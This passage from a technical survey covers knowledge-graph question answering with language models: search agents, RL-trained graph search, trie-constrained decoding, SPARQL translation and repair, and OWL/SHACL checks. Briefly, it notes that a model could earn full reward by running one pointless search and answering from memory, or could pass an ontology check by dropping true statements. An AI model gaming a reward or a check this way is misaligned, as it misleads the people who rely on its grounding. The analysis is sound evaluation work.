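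The constraint chain accounts for part of the gain. On all of CWQ, again with GPT-4.1-mini, the full system scored 67.0, compared with 60.3 when the model had to filter candidates from memory instead of using the chain. Also removing the ability to go back to earlier chains lowered the score to 57.2, and removing the model's filter as well lowered it to 48.2. Allowing the full system five hops instead of four lowered its score from 67.0 to 64.7, although every question can be answered within four.

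Searching over relations roughly halves the number of model calls per question on CWQ, to 10.2, compared with 19.4 for Think-on-Graph and 19.8 for Plan-on-Graph. On WebQSP it takes 4.5 calls, compared with 7.8 and 7.4. The reduction in tokens is smaller. On CWQ the new system used about 17,000 tokens per question, slightly fewer than Think-on-Graph and about half as many as Plan-on-Graph, while on WebQSP it used slightly more than either. Reward on Path used only 382 tokens per WebQSP question, compared with about 7,400 for the new system, but it first had to train a model on the graph's relations. The new system needs only a few examples in its prompts, so developers can use it on a new graph straight away.

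One CWQ question asks which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. Think-on-Graph made 32 calls and Plan-on-Graph made 30, but both stopped using the graph and answered "University of Washington" from parametric knowledge. A lenient reader might accept that answer, but it doesn't match the answer key. Compositional Chain-of-Relations made six calls. Its main chain found the eight teams on Robinson's record, and its constraint chain kept the one with that fight song, Washington Huskies football.

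### Training a small model to search

The agents described so far rely on a general-purpose model that follows instructions. In 2026 several groups instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (Sun, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to search Freebase with a single tool. Given a list of entities and a direction, the tool returns the neighbouring triples. An earlier version took one entity at a time, and models often looked up a few and missed the rest, unintentionally pruning entities, so the new version accepts many at once.

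Training had two stages. In the first, a much larger model received each training question together with the formal query that answers it, and walked the correct path using the tool. The researchers kept only the searches that ended in exactly the right answer, and the small model learned to imitate them. In the second stage, the small model searched without help and received the reward

r = g × m × f(n)

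The factor g is 1 if the model used the tool at least once and ended with a cleanly written answer, and otherwise 0. The factor m is 1 if the answer set is exactly right, and otherwise 0. The last factor depends on the number of searches n:

f(n) = max(0.3, 1 − 0.05 × max(0, n − T))

T is the number of searches allowed without penalty, chosen for each question set based on the larger model's searches. If T were 5, a correct answer after eight searches would score 0.85, and a wrong answer would score 0 regardless of the number of searches.

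| System | Model | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | GPT-4 | 82.6 | 69.5 | 81.4 |
| Plan-on-Graph | GPT-4 | 87.3 | 75.0 | 84.7 |
| Earlier version of the tool, no training | GPT-4o | 91.3 | 75.1 | 86.9 |
| Search-on-Graph-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 91.7 | 88.7 | 90.0 |

An 8B model with training beat much larger models without it, by a wide margin on CWQ. Without training, the 8B model got mixed results from the search tool. It answered about 50% of WebQSP questions correctly with the tool, compared with 62% with no graph, and it also did worse with the tool on CWQ. On GrailQA, however, the tool raised its score from at most 29% to about 55%.

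Most of the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added only about two and a half points on CWQ, but nearly eight when the researchers cut the training set to 2,700 questions. It also shortened the searches slightly, from 4.98 to 4.80 calls on CWQ. The method has only been tried on Freebase, and it needs a formal query for every training question, which most graphs don't come with. As in the other tests, the model received the question's entities already matched to the graph.

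Other systems use different rewards. *KG-Hopper* (2026) rewards the model for every search rather than penalizing long searches, and other language models grade its reasoning. The model may use its parametric knowledge when the graph lacks a fact. *KG-Reasoner* (2026) has a similar set-up, with a 70B model as the grader. *Explore-on-Graph* (2026), which is unrelated to El Khatib and Difallah's similarly named system, first bases the reward on the answer's F1 score and then refines it using paths. It slightly beats Search-on-Graph-R1 on WebQSP and GrailQA and trails it by six points on CWQ, but its model reads a part of the graph that another program selected in advance. *RANGER* (October 2026) trains its agent directly on the graph, without question sets, and a language model supplies the rewards.

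### Reading the search log

An agent's log is more informative than a list of retrieved paths because it can include the options the model rejected. In the Taylor Swift search, a reader could see that the program listed "Blank Space" and the model dropped it. The log also helps people find errors in the graph. In the Think-on-Graph paper, Sun and colleagues describe a question about the spring training stadium of the team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic. The system answered "Bright House Field", an old name for the stadium, and the path led to the outdated triple, which an editor could then correct.

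The log doesn't include the reason for each choice. Think-on-Graph records a score for every path it keeps. When the question was who influenced Arthur Miller and was influenced by Lucian, the path through Shakespeare scored 0.75 and a path from Lucian to Socrates scored 0.2. The Shakespeare path supports the answer, so readers don't need to know how the model arrived at 0.75. But for the three actors kept out of 97, the scores are the only recorded justification, and they probably came from the model's general impression of the actors.

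The decision to stop is similarly opaque. The log records that the model judged the evidence sufficient, even where it wasn't. For another question, about the home state of the team whose fight song is "Renegade", the path ends at the Pittsburgh Steelers and the model adds "Pennsylvania" itself. A careful reader can catch this because no triple on the path contains Pennsylvania.

Compositional Chain-of-Relations leaves the clearest record when its search succeeds, because the final query shows how the model interpreted the question. If the model had attached the nationality condition to the actors, the query would search for directors who had worked with American winners, and a reader could see the mistake. The query also exposes a weakness in the main chain. In a graph where *worked with* also links actors to other actors, *winner → worked with* would return people who have never directed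 a film. When the system uses a fallback, the log records which one, and Liu and colleagues use those records to measure how far the answers rest on the graph. But if the model filtered the candidates itself, the log contains the lists before and after filtering, with no triples to explain the difference.

Search-on-Graph-R1 records every call and every table returned. Its developers describe the graph as the model's only source of knowledge, but the reward doesn't enforce this. A model that runs one pointless search and then gives the right answer from memory earns the full reward. A simple program could catch the crudest cases by checking whether the answer appears in any of the tables, but it would miss cases where the tables list both Hooper and Spielberg and the model chooses between them from memory.

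## Restricting generation to paths that exist in the graph

Even when a program gives an agent a list of options from the graph, the model can still write something that isn't on the list. Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *RouterKGQA* that whole plans written in advance can also contain relations the graph doesn't have, especially when the questions differ from those in training. Constrained decoding prevents such errors. Before the model writes each word, a program blocks every continuation that doesn't follow a path in the graph.

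### Blocking a token

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. The model's probabilities for the next token start out as scores, or logits, one for each token in a vocabulary that can hold more than 128,000. The softmax formula turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ_j e^z(j)

A program then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

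Before each token is chosen, constrained decoding sets the logit of every disallowed token to minus infinity. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, those tokens get a probability of zero, and the probabilities of the remaining tokens increase in proportion so that they sum to 1. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) uses this method with a model that writes the codes of items in a collection.

In the six-triple Oscar example, with each name counted as one token, the model might assign probabilities of 0.5 to Tom Hanks, 0.3 to Daniel Day-Lewis and 0.2 to Colin Firth after "Best Actor Oscar → winner". Hanks has won the award twice, but the graph doesn't list him, so the program blocks him. Dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.5, gives Day-Lewis 0.6 and Firth 0.4.

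Later the model reaches "Tom Hooper → nationality" and assigns a probability of 0.7 to United States and 0.3 to United Kingdom. The graph allows only United Kingdom, so its probability rises to 1 and the model has to write the correct country, although it favoured the wrong one.

### The KG-Trie

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, brought this technique to reasoning paths. (Linhao Luo also led the work on Reasoning on Graphs.) Their system keeps the allowed paths in a prefix tree, or trie, which stores strings so that those with the same beginning share a branch. They call it a KG-Trie. For the Oscar question, a tree of paths up to three hops long looks like this:

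- Best Actor Oscar → winner
  - Colin Firth → worked with → Tom Hooper → nationality → United Kingdom
  - Daniel Day-Lewis → worked with → Steven Spielberg → nationality → United States

A path may also stop early, for example at Spielberg. The system answers a question in five steps.

1. A program collects every path of up to L hops from the question's entities, writes each as a line of text, splits it into tokens and stores it in the tree.
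2. A small language model, trained for the task, reads the question and writes a marker that opens a path. From then on it can write only tokens that continue a branch of the tree.
3. When the path is complete, the model writes a closing marker. The constraint switches off, and the model writes a provisional answer in the ordinary way.
4. The small model does this with a beam search, so one call produces ten paths with ten provisional answers.
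5. A larger model, such as GPT-4o-mini, reads the question, the paths and the provisional answers, and writes the final answer.

For a path w made of tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, a question q and a provisional answer a, the formula is

P(a, w | q) = P(a | q, w) × ∏ᵢ P(wᵢ | q, w₁…wᵢ₋₁) · C(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁)

P is the model's own probability. C is 1 if the tokens up to and including wᵢ begin some path in the tree, and 0 otherwise. C applies only to the path, and a is unrestricted.

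The formula multiplies by 1 or 0 without rescaling, which affects how the paths rank. Suppose the model gives Firth and Day-Lewis 0.5 each and assigns a probability of 1 to each of the next two steps. It then gives Hooper's true nationality 0.3 and Spielberg's 0.95. The Hooper path scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the Spielberg path 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. If the program rescaled after every token, both would score 0.5, and the difference between 0.3 and 0.95 would not affect the ranking. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) lists estimation error and speed as the two main weaknesses of decoding with a trie.

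The constraint is of little use unless the model is trained for the task. With Luo and colleagues' tree, an untrained Llama 3.1 8B answered only 28% of WebQSP questions correctly, and the much larger 70B version answered 39%. The much smaller Qwen2 0.5B reached 87% after training on about 210,000 examples of a question, a path and an answer. The untrained models' paths were also all in the graph, but most were the wrong ones for the question. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports a similar benefit in other kinds of structured writing, with an average improvement of 9.8 points from training a model to work under its constraint.

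Luo and colleagues trained the model on shortest paths, with the drawback that the question about Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild showed.

### What the tree guarantees

Every path the small model completes matches, token for token, a path that the program put in the tree. If the program copied the graph correctly, the path is valid. The program enforces this, so it holds however weak the model is.

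A path that exists in the graph may still be irrelevant to the question. Luo and colleagues give the example "What electorate does Anna Bligh represent?", about an Australian politician. The system generated a path through a government position she had held to its jurisdiction, Queensland, and answered "Queensland". The correct answer was the electoral district of South Brisbane.

The path may also leave out part of what the question asks, even in a case the paper presents as a success. Asked who Niall Ferguson's wife is, the system went from Ferguson to a child, Thomas, and from Thomas to a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is right, but the path shows only that the two have a child together, and parents need not be married. In the terms used for the Oscar question, this path is valid but not supporting.

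The guarantee does not cover the final answer. The larger model could read a path to Hooper and a path to Spielberg and return both names, or return a director who appears in neither. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also note in their survey, *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, that the constraint covers neither the provisional answers nor their combination. Yet precision depends heavily on the larger model. When Luo and colleagues removed it and returned the provisional answers instead, precision fell from 80% to 58% on WebQSP and from 61% to 33% on CWQ. As in Reasoning on Graphs, the step that removes most of the wrong answers leaves no record.

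The constraint can correct the model, but it also forces the model to repeat errors in the graph. If the graph listed Hooper as American, the tree would allow only United States, and a model that gave United Kingdom a probability of 0.9 would still have to write the false triple. Luo and colleagues suggest building trees for popular entities in advance to save time, but corrections to the graph would then not affect answers until someone rebuilt the trees.

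If a triple is missing from the graph, the model can't include it in the path, even if it learned the fact in training. Luo and colleagues give the example of a question asking who plays Ken Barlow in the soap opera *Coronation Street*. The graph didn't contain the actor, William Roache, and the system answered "Ken Barlow". *TRIAGE* warns that such failures are silent, because the output doesn't show whether the graph or the model is at fault.

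### The claim of zero hallucination

Luo and colleagues claim "zero reasoning hallucination", by which they mean only that the paths are fully grounded in the graph. They acknowledge that wrong or missing facts in the graph can still mislead. Their measure, the faithful reasoning ratio, is the share of correctly answered questions whose path is in the graph. "Faithful" here means only that the path is valid, and the ratio does not measure whether the answer depended on it.

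The ratio was 100% on both WebQSP and CWQ because the program allows only paths that exist in the graph. It would also be 100% for the wrong answers, including "Queensland", so the validity of a path can't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Without the constraint, the model could generate a false triple, which a checking program could detect.

Without the constraint, accuracy on WebQSP fell, and so did the share of correct answers that came with a path in the graph. On CWQ, accuracy barely changed, but that share fell to 48.1%. In one example, the unconstrained model was asked for the home town of the American football player JaMarcus Russell. It wrote that he was born in Tampa and then gave the correct answer, Mobile, Alabama. With the constraint, the model gave the same answer with a correct path.

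A constraint can therefore greatly improve the record without improving accuracy much. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) compares models choosing one item from a long list, with and without a trie. The trie made every output valid and gave the highest accuracy in 21 of 24 combinations of model and question set. In the other three, strong models scored one to five points higher without it.

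### Scores, then and since

The first four rows of the table use Luo and colleagues' figures, including those they copied from earlier papers. The last two come from Yuan and colleagues, who reran the method.

| System | WebQSP Hit | WebQSP F1 | CWQ Hit | CWQ F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph, GPT-4 | 82.6 | – | 68.5 | – |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 85.7 | 70.8 | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Graph-constrained Reasoning, ChatGPT | 92.6 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 60.9 |
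| Graph-constrained Reasoning, GPT-4o-mini | 92.2 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 61.7 |
| The same, rerun | 91.7 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.9 |
| RouterKGQA | 91.2 | 86.4 | 89.7 | 83.8 |

The rerun reproduced the original scores to within about a point. Yuan and colleagues put the method's cost on WebQSP at $0.89 per 10,000 questions, compared with $19.35 for Think-on-Graph. But newer systems score much higher, particularly on CWQ. RouterKGQA's small model was trained on formal queries and writes the question's conditions separately from the path, so that a program can check them.

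The results by question type show why that helps. Graph-constrained Reasoning had an F1 of 62.4 on CWQ questions that chain several facts together, 49.6 on those that compare values, and 45.1 on superlatives, such as which of several countries is the largest. A path can lead to one country's area, but finding the largest country requires comparing the areas of all of them. When Yuan and colleagues filtered the method's answers with their conditions, its F1 rose to 84.0 on WebQSP and 68.1 on CWQ, although Hit on WebQSP fell by more than four points.

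Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Last Layer Logits to Logic*, also found that Graph-constrained Reasoning followed irrelevant paths on more than 27 of the 100 CWQ questions they examined.

The method works on new graphs without retraining, since a program can build the tree from any graph and the graph supplies the relation names. On 100 questions from each of three other sets, it raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 85% to 92% on general facts, from 79% to 85% on common sense, and from 64% to 66%, a gain of two questions, on medicine. On KGQAGen-10k, a harder set built from Wikidata, GPT-4o got 59% right with the method and 54% without it, according to *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025).

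### How far the tree can reach

The number of paths grows quickly with length. If each entity has E edges on average, the search covers up to E^L paths of L hops. With 20 edges per entity, that is 400 paths for two hops, 8,000 for three and 160,000 for four. In practice the trees for WebQSP were small, at about 0.5 MB for two hops, 2.5 MB for three and 7.5 MB for four. Preparing a two-hop tree, including finding the question's entities, took about 0.28 seconds.

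Luo and colleagues limited paths to two hops for both question sets because performance on WebQSP peaked there and longer paths added noise. WebQSP was a poor basis for that choice because, by Liu and colleagues' count, only six of its questions need three or more hops, compared with 560 in CWQ. On CWQ questions of that length, Graph-constrained Reasoning's F1 dropped to 43.8, from 62.4 on two-hop questions, though Reasoning on Graphs scored even lower. The limit is tighter in Freebase, which often places a nameless node between two entities. In the Bligh path, the nameless node "m.0cr320w" took one of the two hops.

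A two-hop tree for the Oscar question would end at Hooper and Spielberg. Both paths would be valid, but neither would include nationality, so the larger model would have to rely on its training to identify which director is American.

The time needed to look up the allowed tokens varies between systems. In *GRAFT* (2026), which uses a trie to find scientific papers, the lookup takes negligible time compared with the model's own computation. *Vectorizing the Trie* reports severe delays with simple implementations on the specialized chips that run language models. If the trie is stored on an ordinary processor, that processor and the chip have to exchange data at every token, which matters most for a service that handles many requests at once. Graph-constrained Reasoning took 3.6 seconds per WebQSP question, compared with 16.1 for Think-on-Graph.

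### Variants

*Decoding on Graphs* (2024) lets the model write a chain of triples that can branch, rather than a single path. Each triple in this "well-formed chain" must be in the graph and share an entity with the question or with an earlier triple. After reaching Spielberg, for example, the model could go back and add a second fact about Day-Lewis. The program updates the tree as the model writes, so it needn't list every long path beforehand.

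Li and colleagues take on the problem of irrelevant paths. They block tokens outside the graph as before, but also raise the logits of tokens that fit the question. A small similarity model first picks the paths closest to the question in meaning. The language model then computes its logits twice, once with those paths in the prompt and once with them masked, and the program combines the two:

z = 2 × z(paths shown) − z(paths masked)

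Suppose the next relation could be *worked with* or *spouse*, both of which are in the graph. *Worked with* has a logit of 3 when the paths are shown and 1 when they are masked, while *spouse* has 3.5 in both cases. *Spouse* has the higher ordinary logit, but the adjustment raises *worked with* to 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and leaves *spouse* at 3.5.

With Llama 3.1 8B, this method reached a Hit of 95.4 on WebQSP and 80.8 on CWQ. Removing the graph filter lowered the score by nine points on WebQSP but by just over one on CWQ, where removing the adjustment for relevance lowered it by almost seven. The method's F1 was 63.3 on WebQSP and 45.0 on CWQ, well below Graph-constrained Reasoning's. It follows up to 20 paths at once, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it does not filter out every wrong one.

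*ClaimPKG* (2025) applies the constraint to fact-checking, where it helps a system decide whether a graph supports or refutes a written claim.

*Conformal Path Reasoning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee about the answer instead of the path. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of answers large enough to contain a correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The standard method scores how badly the correct answer fits for each question in a batch whose answers are known. With 99 such questions and a 90% target, the 90th-lowest score becomes the cutoff, and for a new question the system returns every answer that scores no worse. Lin and colleagues compute the scores from paths. Compared with earlier conformal methods for graphs, theirs raised the share of questions whose set contained a correct answer by 45% and cut the size of the sets by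 52%.

The 90% is an average over questions like the ones used to set the cutoff, and it does not guarantee any single answer. For the Oscar question, the set could be {Hooper, Spielberg} and still count as a success.

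## Formal queries, ontologies and rule engines

In Graph-constrained Reasoning a program controls the path, but a language model still chooses the answer. Other designs have a program produce or check the answer, and use the model only to translate the question or word the result. A person can then read how the program sorted the right candidates from the wrong ones, a step that left no record in the earlier systems.

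### The Oscar question in SPARQL

SPARQL is the standard language for querying RDF graphs. A basic SPARQL query is a list of triples in which names that begin with a question mark stand for unknown entities. Leaving out the web addresses that a real query needs, a language model could translate the Oscar question like this:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?director WHERE {
  :Best_Actor_Oscar  :winner       ?actor .
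  ?actor             :worked_with  ?director .
  ?director          :nationality  :United_States .
}
```

The database finds every way to fill in `?actor` and `?director` that turns all three lines into triples from the graph. In the toy graph, only Day-Lewis and Spielberg fit all three, so the query returns Spielberg. On the full graph, the same query would cover all 97 winners without pruning or relying on a model's memory.

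The result is exact for this query, because the database returns every match in the graph and nothing else. In practice, the query therefore works under the closed-world assumption.

The model's translation of the question into a query is the weak point. If the model writes `:nominee` instead of `:winner`, the database returns American directors who have worked with any nominee. Every name returned satisfies the query, so the mistake isn't visible in the result.

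People also choose the wrong relation when they write queries. A 2025 contest in query translation included the question "When did the Apollo 11 mission land on the moon?" Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2025) found in *SPARQL-LLM* that the organizers' reference query retrieves `launchDate`. Apollo 11 took off on 16 July 1969 and landed on the Moon on 20 July, so the reference answer gives the date of the wrong event. Their system chose `landingDate`, which they count as correct. Even that relation could be ambiguous, since the mission also landed when it returned to Earth.

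*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) recommends translating the query back into plain language and showing the translation to the person who asked. The wording "the date on which Apollo 11 was launched" would let someone who has never seen SPARQL spot the mistake.

### How often translation fails

Failure rates vary widely with the graph, the questions and the amount of training. The 2026 TEXT2SPARQL contest had 50 questions on DBpedia, a public graph extracted from Wikipedia, and 50 on a private company's graph. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues report in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (2026) that their system won every part. *Agentic SPARQL* (2026) tested agents on a harder task, questions that need facts from several databases. In *SAGA* (2026), Zhang and Tsuda built an agent that writes queries step by step without training on the graph. In *GGC* (2026),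 Yang, Nguyen and colleagues instead trained a small model on about 12,000 questions about films and tested it on 31,570 others from the same collection.

| System | Questions | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQL-LLM with GPT-5.2 | DBpedia, English and Spanish | F1 72 and 78 |
| Runner-up in the contest | DBpedia, English and Spanish | F1 61 and 49 |
| SPARQL-LLM with GPT-5.2 | Company graph, English and German | F1 85 and 81 |
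| Runner-up in the contest | Company graph, English and German | F1 64 and 62 |
| Agent with GPT-5.2 | Several databases at once | 42 to 45 correct |
| SAGA with gpt-oss-120B | Six Wikidata sets | F1 from 21 to 65 |
| SAGA with gpt-oss-120B | WebQSP, CWQ and GrailQA | F1 40, 15 and 58 |
| Trained Llama 3.2 3B | Films | 90 correct |

Every other entry in the contest scored below 40 on DBpedia. SPARQL-LLM had the advantage of a large store of example questions and their queries, including those from the previous year's contest. In earlier tests without examples, its scores had fallen sharply. Training makes an even bigger difference than examples. RouterKGQA, whose small model learned from formal queries, reached an F1 of 83.8 on CWQ, compared with 15 for SAGA.

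Flaws in the tests cause some of the measured failures. Smeros and colleagues sorted 43 mismatches on the English DBpedia questions from 2025 and judged that the reference query was worse than the generated one in 11 of them. Another 20 arose because DBpedia stores the same relation under two prefixes, so that `dbo:origin` counted as right and `dbp:origin` as wrong. *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 0.22 on the same family of questions and attributes this partly to ambiguous or faulty items.

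In practice, most wrong queries still run. Yang and colleagues' trained model wrote 3,085 wrong queries. Of these, 77.7% had the wrong meaning, 21.1% had faulty syntax, and in the rest the reference query was wrong. Many of the wrong queries were too broad, as the Oscar query would be without its last line. Across the whole test, the model found 86% of the correct answers, but only 38% of what it returned was correct.

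Other errors make a query return nothing. SPINACH, an agent that SAGA's developers used for comparison, got an empty result on 75.5% of the questions in one Wikidata set.

### Error messages and repair

If a query fails, a program can send the error message to the model and ask for a new query. SPARQL-LLM works this way. The SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics runs it as a public chat service on its Expasy website, for biologists who want to query the institute's knowledge graphs without learning SPARQL.

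One example is the question "What is the HGNC symbol for the P68871 protein?" An HGNC symbol is the standard short name of a human gene.

1. The model splits the question into parts and names the classes likely to be involved, here Protein and Gene.
2. A program fetches similar example queries and the relevant part of the graph's schema.
3. The model writes a query.
4. A checker compares every triple in the query with the schema. Here it finds that the query asks for the `label` of an entity whose class has no such relation, and tells the model which relations the class does have. The model changes `label` to `comment`.
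5. Once the query passes, usually within three rounds, the database runs it and the model puts the result into words.

The check adds little overhead, and scores fell without it. But `launchDate` is a valid relation for a space mission, so the checker would accept the Apollo query. Biology questions are also much harder than the contest's. On questions about UniProt, a protein database, the system had an F1 of only 41 with older OpenAI models. Some of the biology queries contain ten times as many triples as those in the contest.

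The wording of the error message matters. Handschuh and colleagues had a model repair faulty rules, which are similar to queries in this respect. The first repair succeeded in 5 of 10 runs when the message was `expected ";"` and in all 10 when it named the fix.

Errors of meaning are harder to correct. Yang and colleagues trained a second model to correct queries, and a third, much smaller one to decide which queries needed correcting. Running every query through the corrector raised accuracy only from 90.2% to 92.3%, while correcting only the flagged ones raised it to 98.27%. Most of the difference, about 1,900 queries, came from correct queries that the corrector spoiled. Also telling the models what happened when the query ran raised accuracy only slightly further, to 98.70%. These are very good results, but they come from one narrow set of questions and models trained on each other's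 mistakes.

Mohr, Dujany and Freitas (2026), in *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL*, had a model critique the meaning of each query as well as its syntax. The system uses the critique to identify the stage that went wrong and redoes the work from there. This raised F1 by 2.3 to 3.3 points. Better matching of the question's phrases to the schema raised it by an average of 6.1 points. One of their examples asks about "stakes in unlisted companies", which a schema might call `PrivateEquity`, sharing no words with the question.

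The limits of repair are clearest when a program can check a translation's meaning. *FOL-Proof* (2026) studies translation into logic rather than SPARQL. Its verifier rejected 500 translations, and the model had up to three attempts to repair each. Retrying without feedback succeeded in 4.8% of cases, and retrying with the verifier's diagnosis in 22.8%. The rate rose to 62.6% only when the model could see the formulas the verifier would accept, which comes close to giving it the answer.

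### Four kinds of ontology statement

An ontology can catch some errors that a database does not detect. Smeros and colleagues give the example of a reference query for "Which country has the highest population?" that selects whatever has the largest population, without requiring it to be a country. On the contest's data it returns Mudikandam, an Indian village listed with 9.2 quintillion inhabitants. That is about the largest number a 64-bit integer can hold, which suggests a software fault. Their own query required a country and returned the Commonwealth of Nations, which the data wrongly lists as a country.

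Ontologies for web data use OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which builds on a simpler vocabulary called RDFS. Four statements are enough to show how it works:

```
:Director     rdfs:subClassOf   :Person .
:nationality  rdfs:domain       :Person .
:nationality  rdfs:range        :Country .
:Award        owl:disjointWith  :Country .
```

- The subclass statement means that every director is a person. From (Steven Spielberg, type, Director), a reasoner derives that Spielberg is a person.
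- The domain statement means that anything with a nationality is a person.
- The range statement means that anything that serves as a nationality is a country.
- The disjointness statement means that nothing is both an award and a country.

In OWL, the domain and range statements are rules for drawing conclusions, not restrictions on what people may enter. Suppose a faulty extraction program adds the triple (Steven Spielberg, nationality, Best Actor Oscar). An OWL reasoner applies the range statement and derives that the Best Actor Oscar is a country. The graph already lists it as an award, but a thing can belong to many classes, just as Spielberg is both a director and a person. Without the fourth line, the reasoner therefore finds no contradiction and adds a new falsehood to the faulty triple. The fourth line prevents anything from being both a country and an award, so the reasoner reports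 that the graph is inconsistent.

SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, does treat such statements as restrictions. A SHACL "shape" describes what the data must look like:

```
:NationalityShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetSubjectsOf :nationality ;
  sh:property [ sh:path :nationality ; sh:class :Country ] .
```

For every entity with a nationality, a validator checks that the graph lists the value as a country. If the value is the Best Actor Oscar, which the graph lists only as an award, the validator reports an error, whether or not anyone has declared countries and awards to be disjoint classes.

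| Check on the faulty triple | Classes not declared disjoint | Classes declared disjoint |
|---|---|---|
| OWL reasoner | Accepts it and derives that the Oscar is a country | Reports a contradiction |
| SHACL validator on the original triples | Reports an error | Reports an error |
| SHACL validator after the reasoner has added its conclusions | Accepts it | The reasoner has already reported a contradiction |

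Running both tools can hide the error in the last row. Once the reasoner has added "the Best Actor Oscar is a country" to the graph, the graph satisfies the shape.

SHACL's strictness can also lead it to reject correct data. If the graph never lists the United Kingdom as a country, the validator reports an error for Hooper's correct nationality, whereas the OWL reasoner infers that the United Kingdom is a country. In effect, SHACL makes the closed-world assumption here, while OWL makes the open-world assumption.

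A contradiction comes with a short explanation, here the faulty triple, the range statement, the Oscar's listing as an award and the disjointness statement. These four can't all be true, but the reasoner can't determine which one is wrong. Deleting the disjointness statement would remove the contradiction, just as deleting the faulty triple would.

### Soundness and completeness

Classical reasoners come with two guarantees, which Barua (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, contrasts with the unreliable reasoning of language models. Write Γ for the facts and rules, Γ ⊢ φ if the reasoner derives φ from them, and Γ ⊨ φ if φ holds in every situation in which all of Γ holds. Then

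- a reasoner is sound if Γ ⊢ φ implies Γ ⊨ φ, so everything it derives really follows;
- a reasoner is complete if Γ ⊨ φ implies Γ ⊢ φ, so it derives everything that follows.

A program that concluded "Valparaíso is a capital" from "all capitals are cities" and "Valparaíso is a city" would be unsound. A program that could not chain subclass statements, and so never concluded that directors are people from "all directors are filmmakers" and "all filmmakers are people", would be incomplete.

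Barua describes soundness as "no false conclusions", which is right only if the facts and rules are true. The reasoner that concluded the Oscar was a country, for example, was sound. Completeness covers only what follows from Γ, so it doesn't help with a fact that nobody entered.

Developers often give up complete reasoning for speed. SPARQL-LLM's checker compares a query with the schema but skips full ontology reasoning, and Smeros and colleagues say they therefore can't guarantee that a query means the right thing. A complete reasoner couldn't guarantee it either, because a query can mean the wrong thing without breaking any rule, as the Apollo query does.

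### Ontology checks on what a model writes

Reasoners can also check a model's contributions to the ontology itself. In *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (2026), a language model writes definitions of new classes and then turns them into formal statements. A reasoner looks for unsatisfiable classes, meaning classes that can't have any members, such as one that is a subclass of both Award and Country. If it finds one, the program sends the model the faulty statements and a history of earlier attempts, and the model revises the statements but not the written definition. This repeats until the reasoner finds no contradictions or the attempts run out. A model could pass this test by dropping any statement that caused a contradiction, even a true one, so someone still has to compare the result with the definition.

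*Symbolic Separation* (2026) applies a similar check to queries, which must conform to the ontology before they reach the database.

SAGA uses domains even earlier, while the agent is still choosing relations. Zhang and Tsuda examined 111 questions that SPINACH had answered wrongly and found that in 41 of them the agent had applied a relation to the wrong kind of entity, such as using one meant for biological species on a human. When SAGA's agent looks up an entity, a program first removes every relation whose declared domain doesn't fit the entity's class. For the novel *The Call of the Wild*, it removed 12 of 24 relations, including those meant for people or countries, and kept ones such as *genre*. It always keeps relations with no declared domain.

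This filter treats the domain as a restriction, as SHACL would, and has the same problem with incomplete data. Across four question sets, it removed 25.8% of the candidate triples but also 37.9% of the relations that the correct queries needed. Some of Wikidata's declared domains are too narrow, and some entities belong to the right class only indirectly.

The filter still helped on balance. Without it, the average F1 over five Wikidata sets fell by 5 points from 49. But when Zhang and Tsuda hid some of the declared domains, the scores varied erratically, and the average was lower with three quarters of the domains available than with none. An older method, in which a program checks the finished query against the ontology and requests repairs, scored far below SAGA on every set. That comparison is weak evidence about when to check, since SAGA's agent also explores the graph as it writes the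 query.

### Rules that derive the answer

A rule engine holds facts and if-then rules, and applies the rules until nothing new follows. Barua explains the classic way of reading a rule B ← A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ as an instruction, which is that to prove B, one proves each of the A's. A rule for the Oscar question could be

qualifies(d) ← winner(Best Actor Oscar, a), worked with(a, d), nationality(d, United States)

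To prove that Spielberg qualifies, the engine finds an actor a, here Day-Lewis, for whom all three conditions are facts in the graph. The proof is a supporting path by construction, as long as the rule captures the question. Experts can check the rule once and then rely on it, whereas a query is written anew for each question.

Handschuh and colleagues put a language model on both sides of such an engine. One of their examples is a university admissions office.

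1. An applicant writes, "Hi, I am Nora. Am I admitted to the Master in Business Innovation?"
2. The model turns this into three fields: the kind of request, the programme and the applicant.
3. The rules check each field against a fixed list. If the programme doesn't exist, the engine refuses the request and gives the reason.
4. The rules derive "admitted" or "not admitted" from the stored facts.
5. The model receives the decision and writes a friendly sentence.
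6. A program accepts the sentence only if it contains the decision.

Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the last check. Because "not admitted" contains "admitted", the sentence "You are not admitted" passes even when Nora has a place. They suggest having the model also return the decision in a separate field, which a program can compare exactly.

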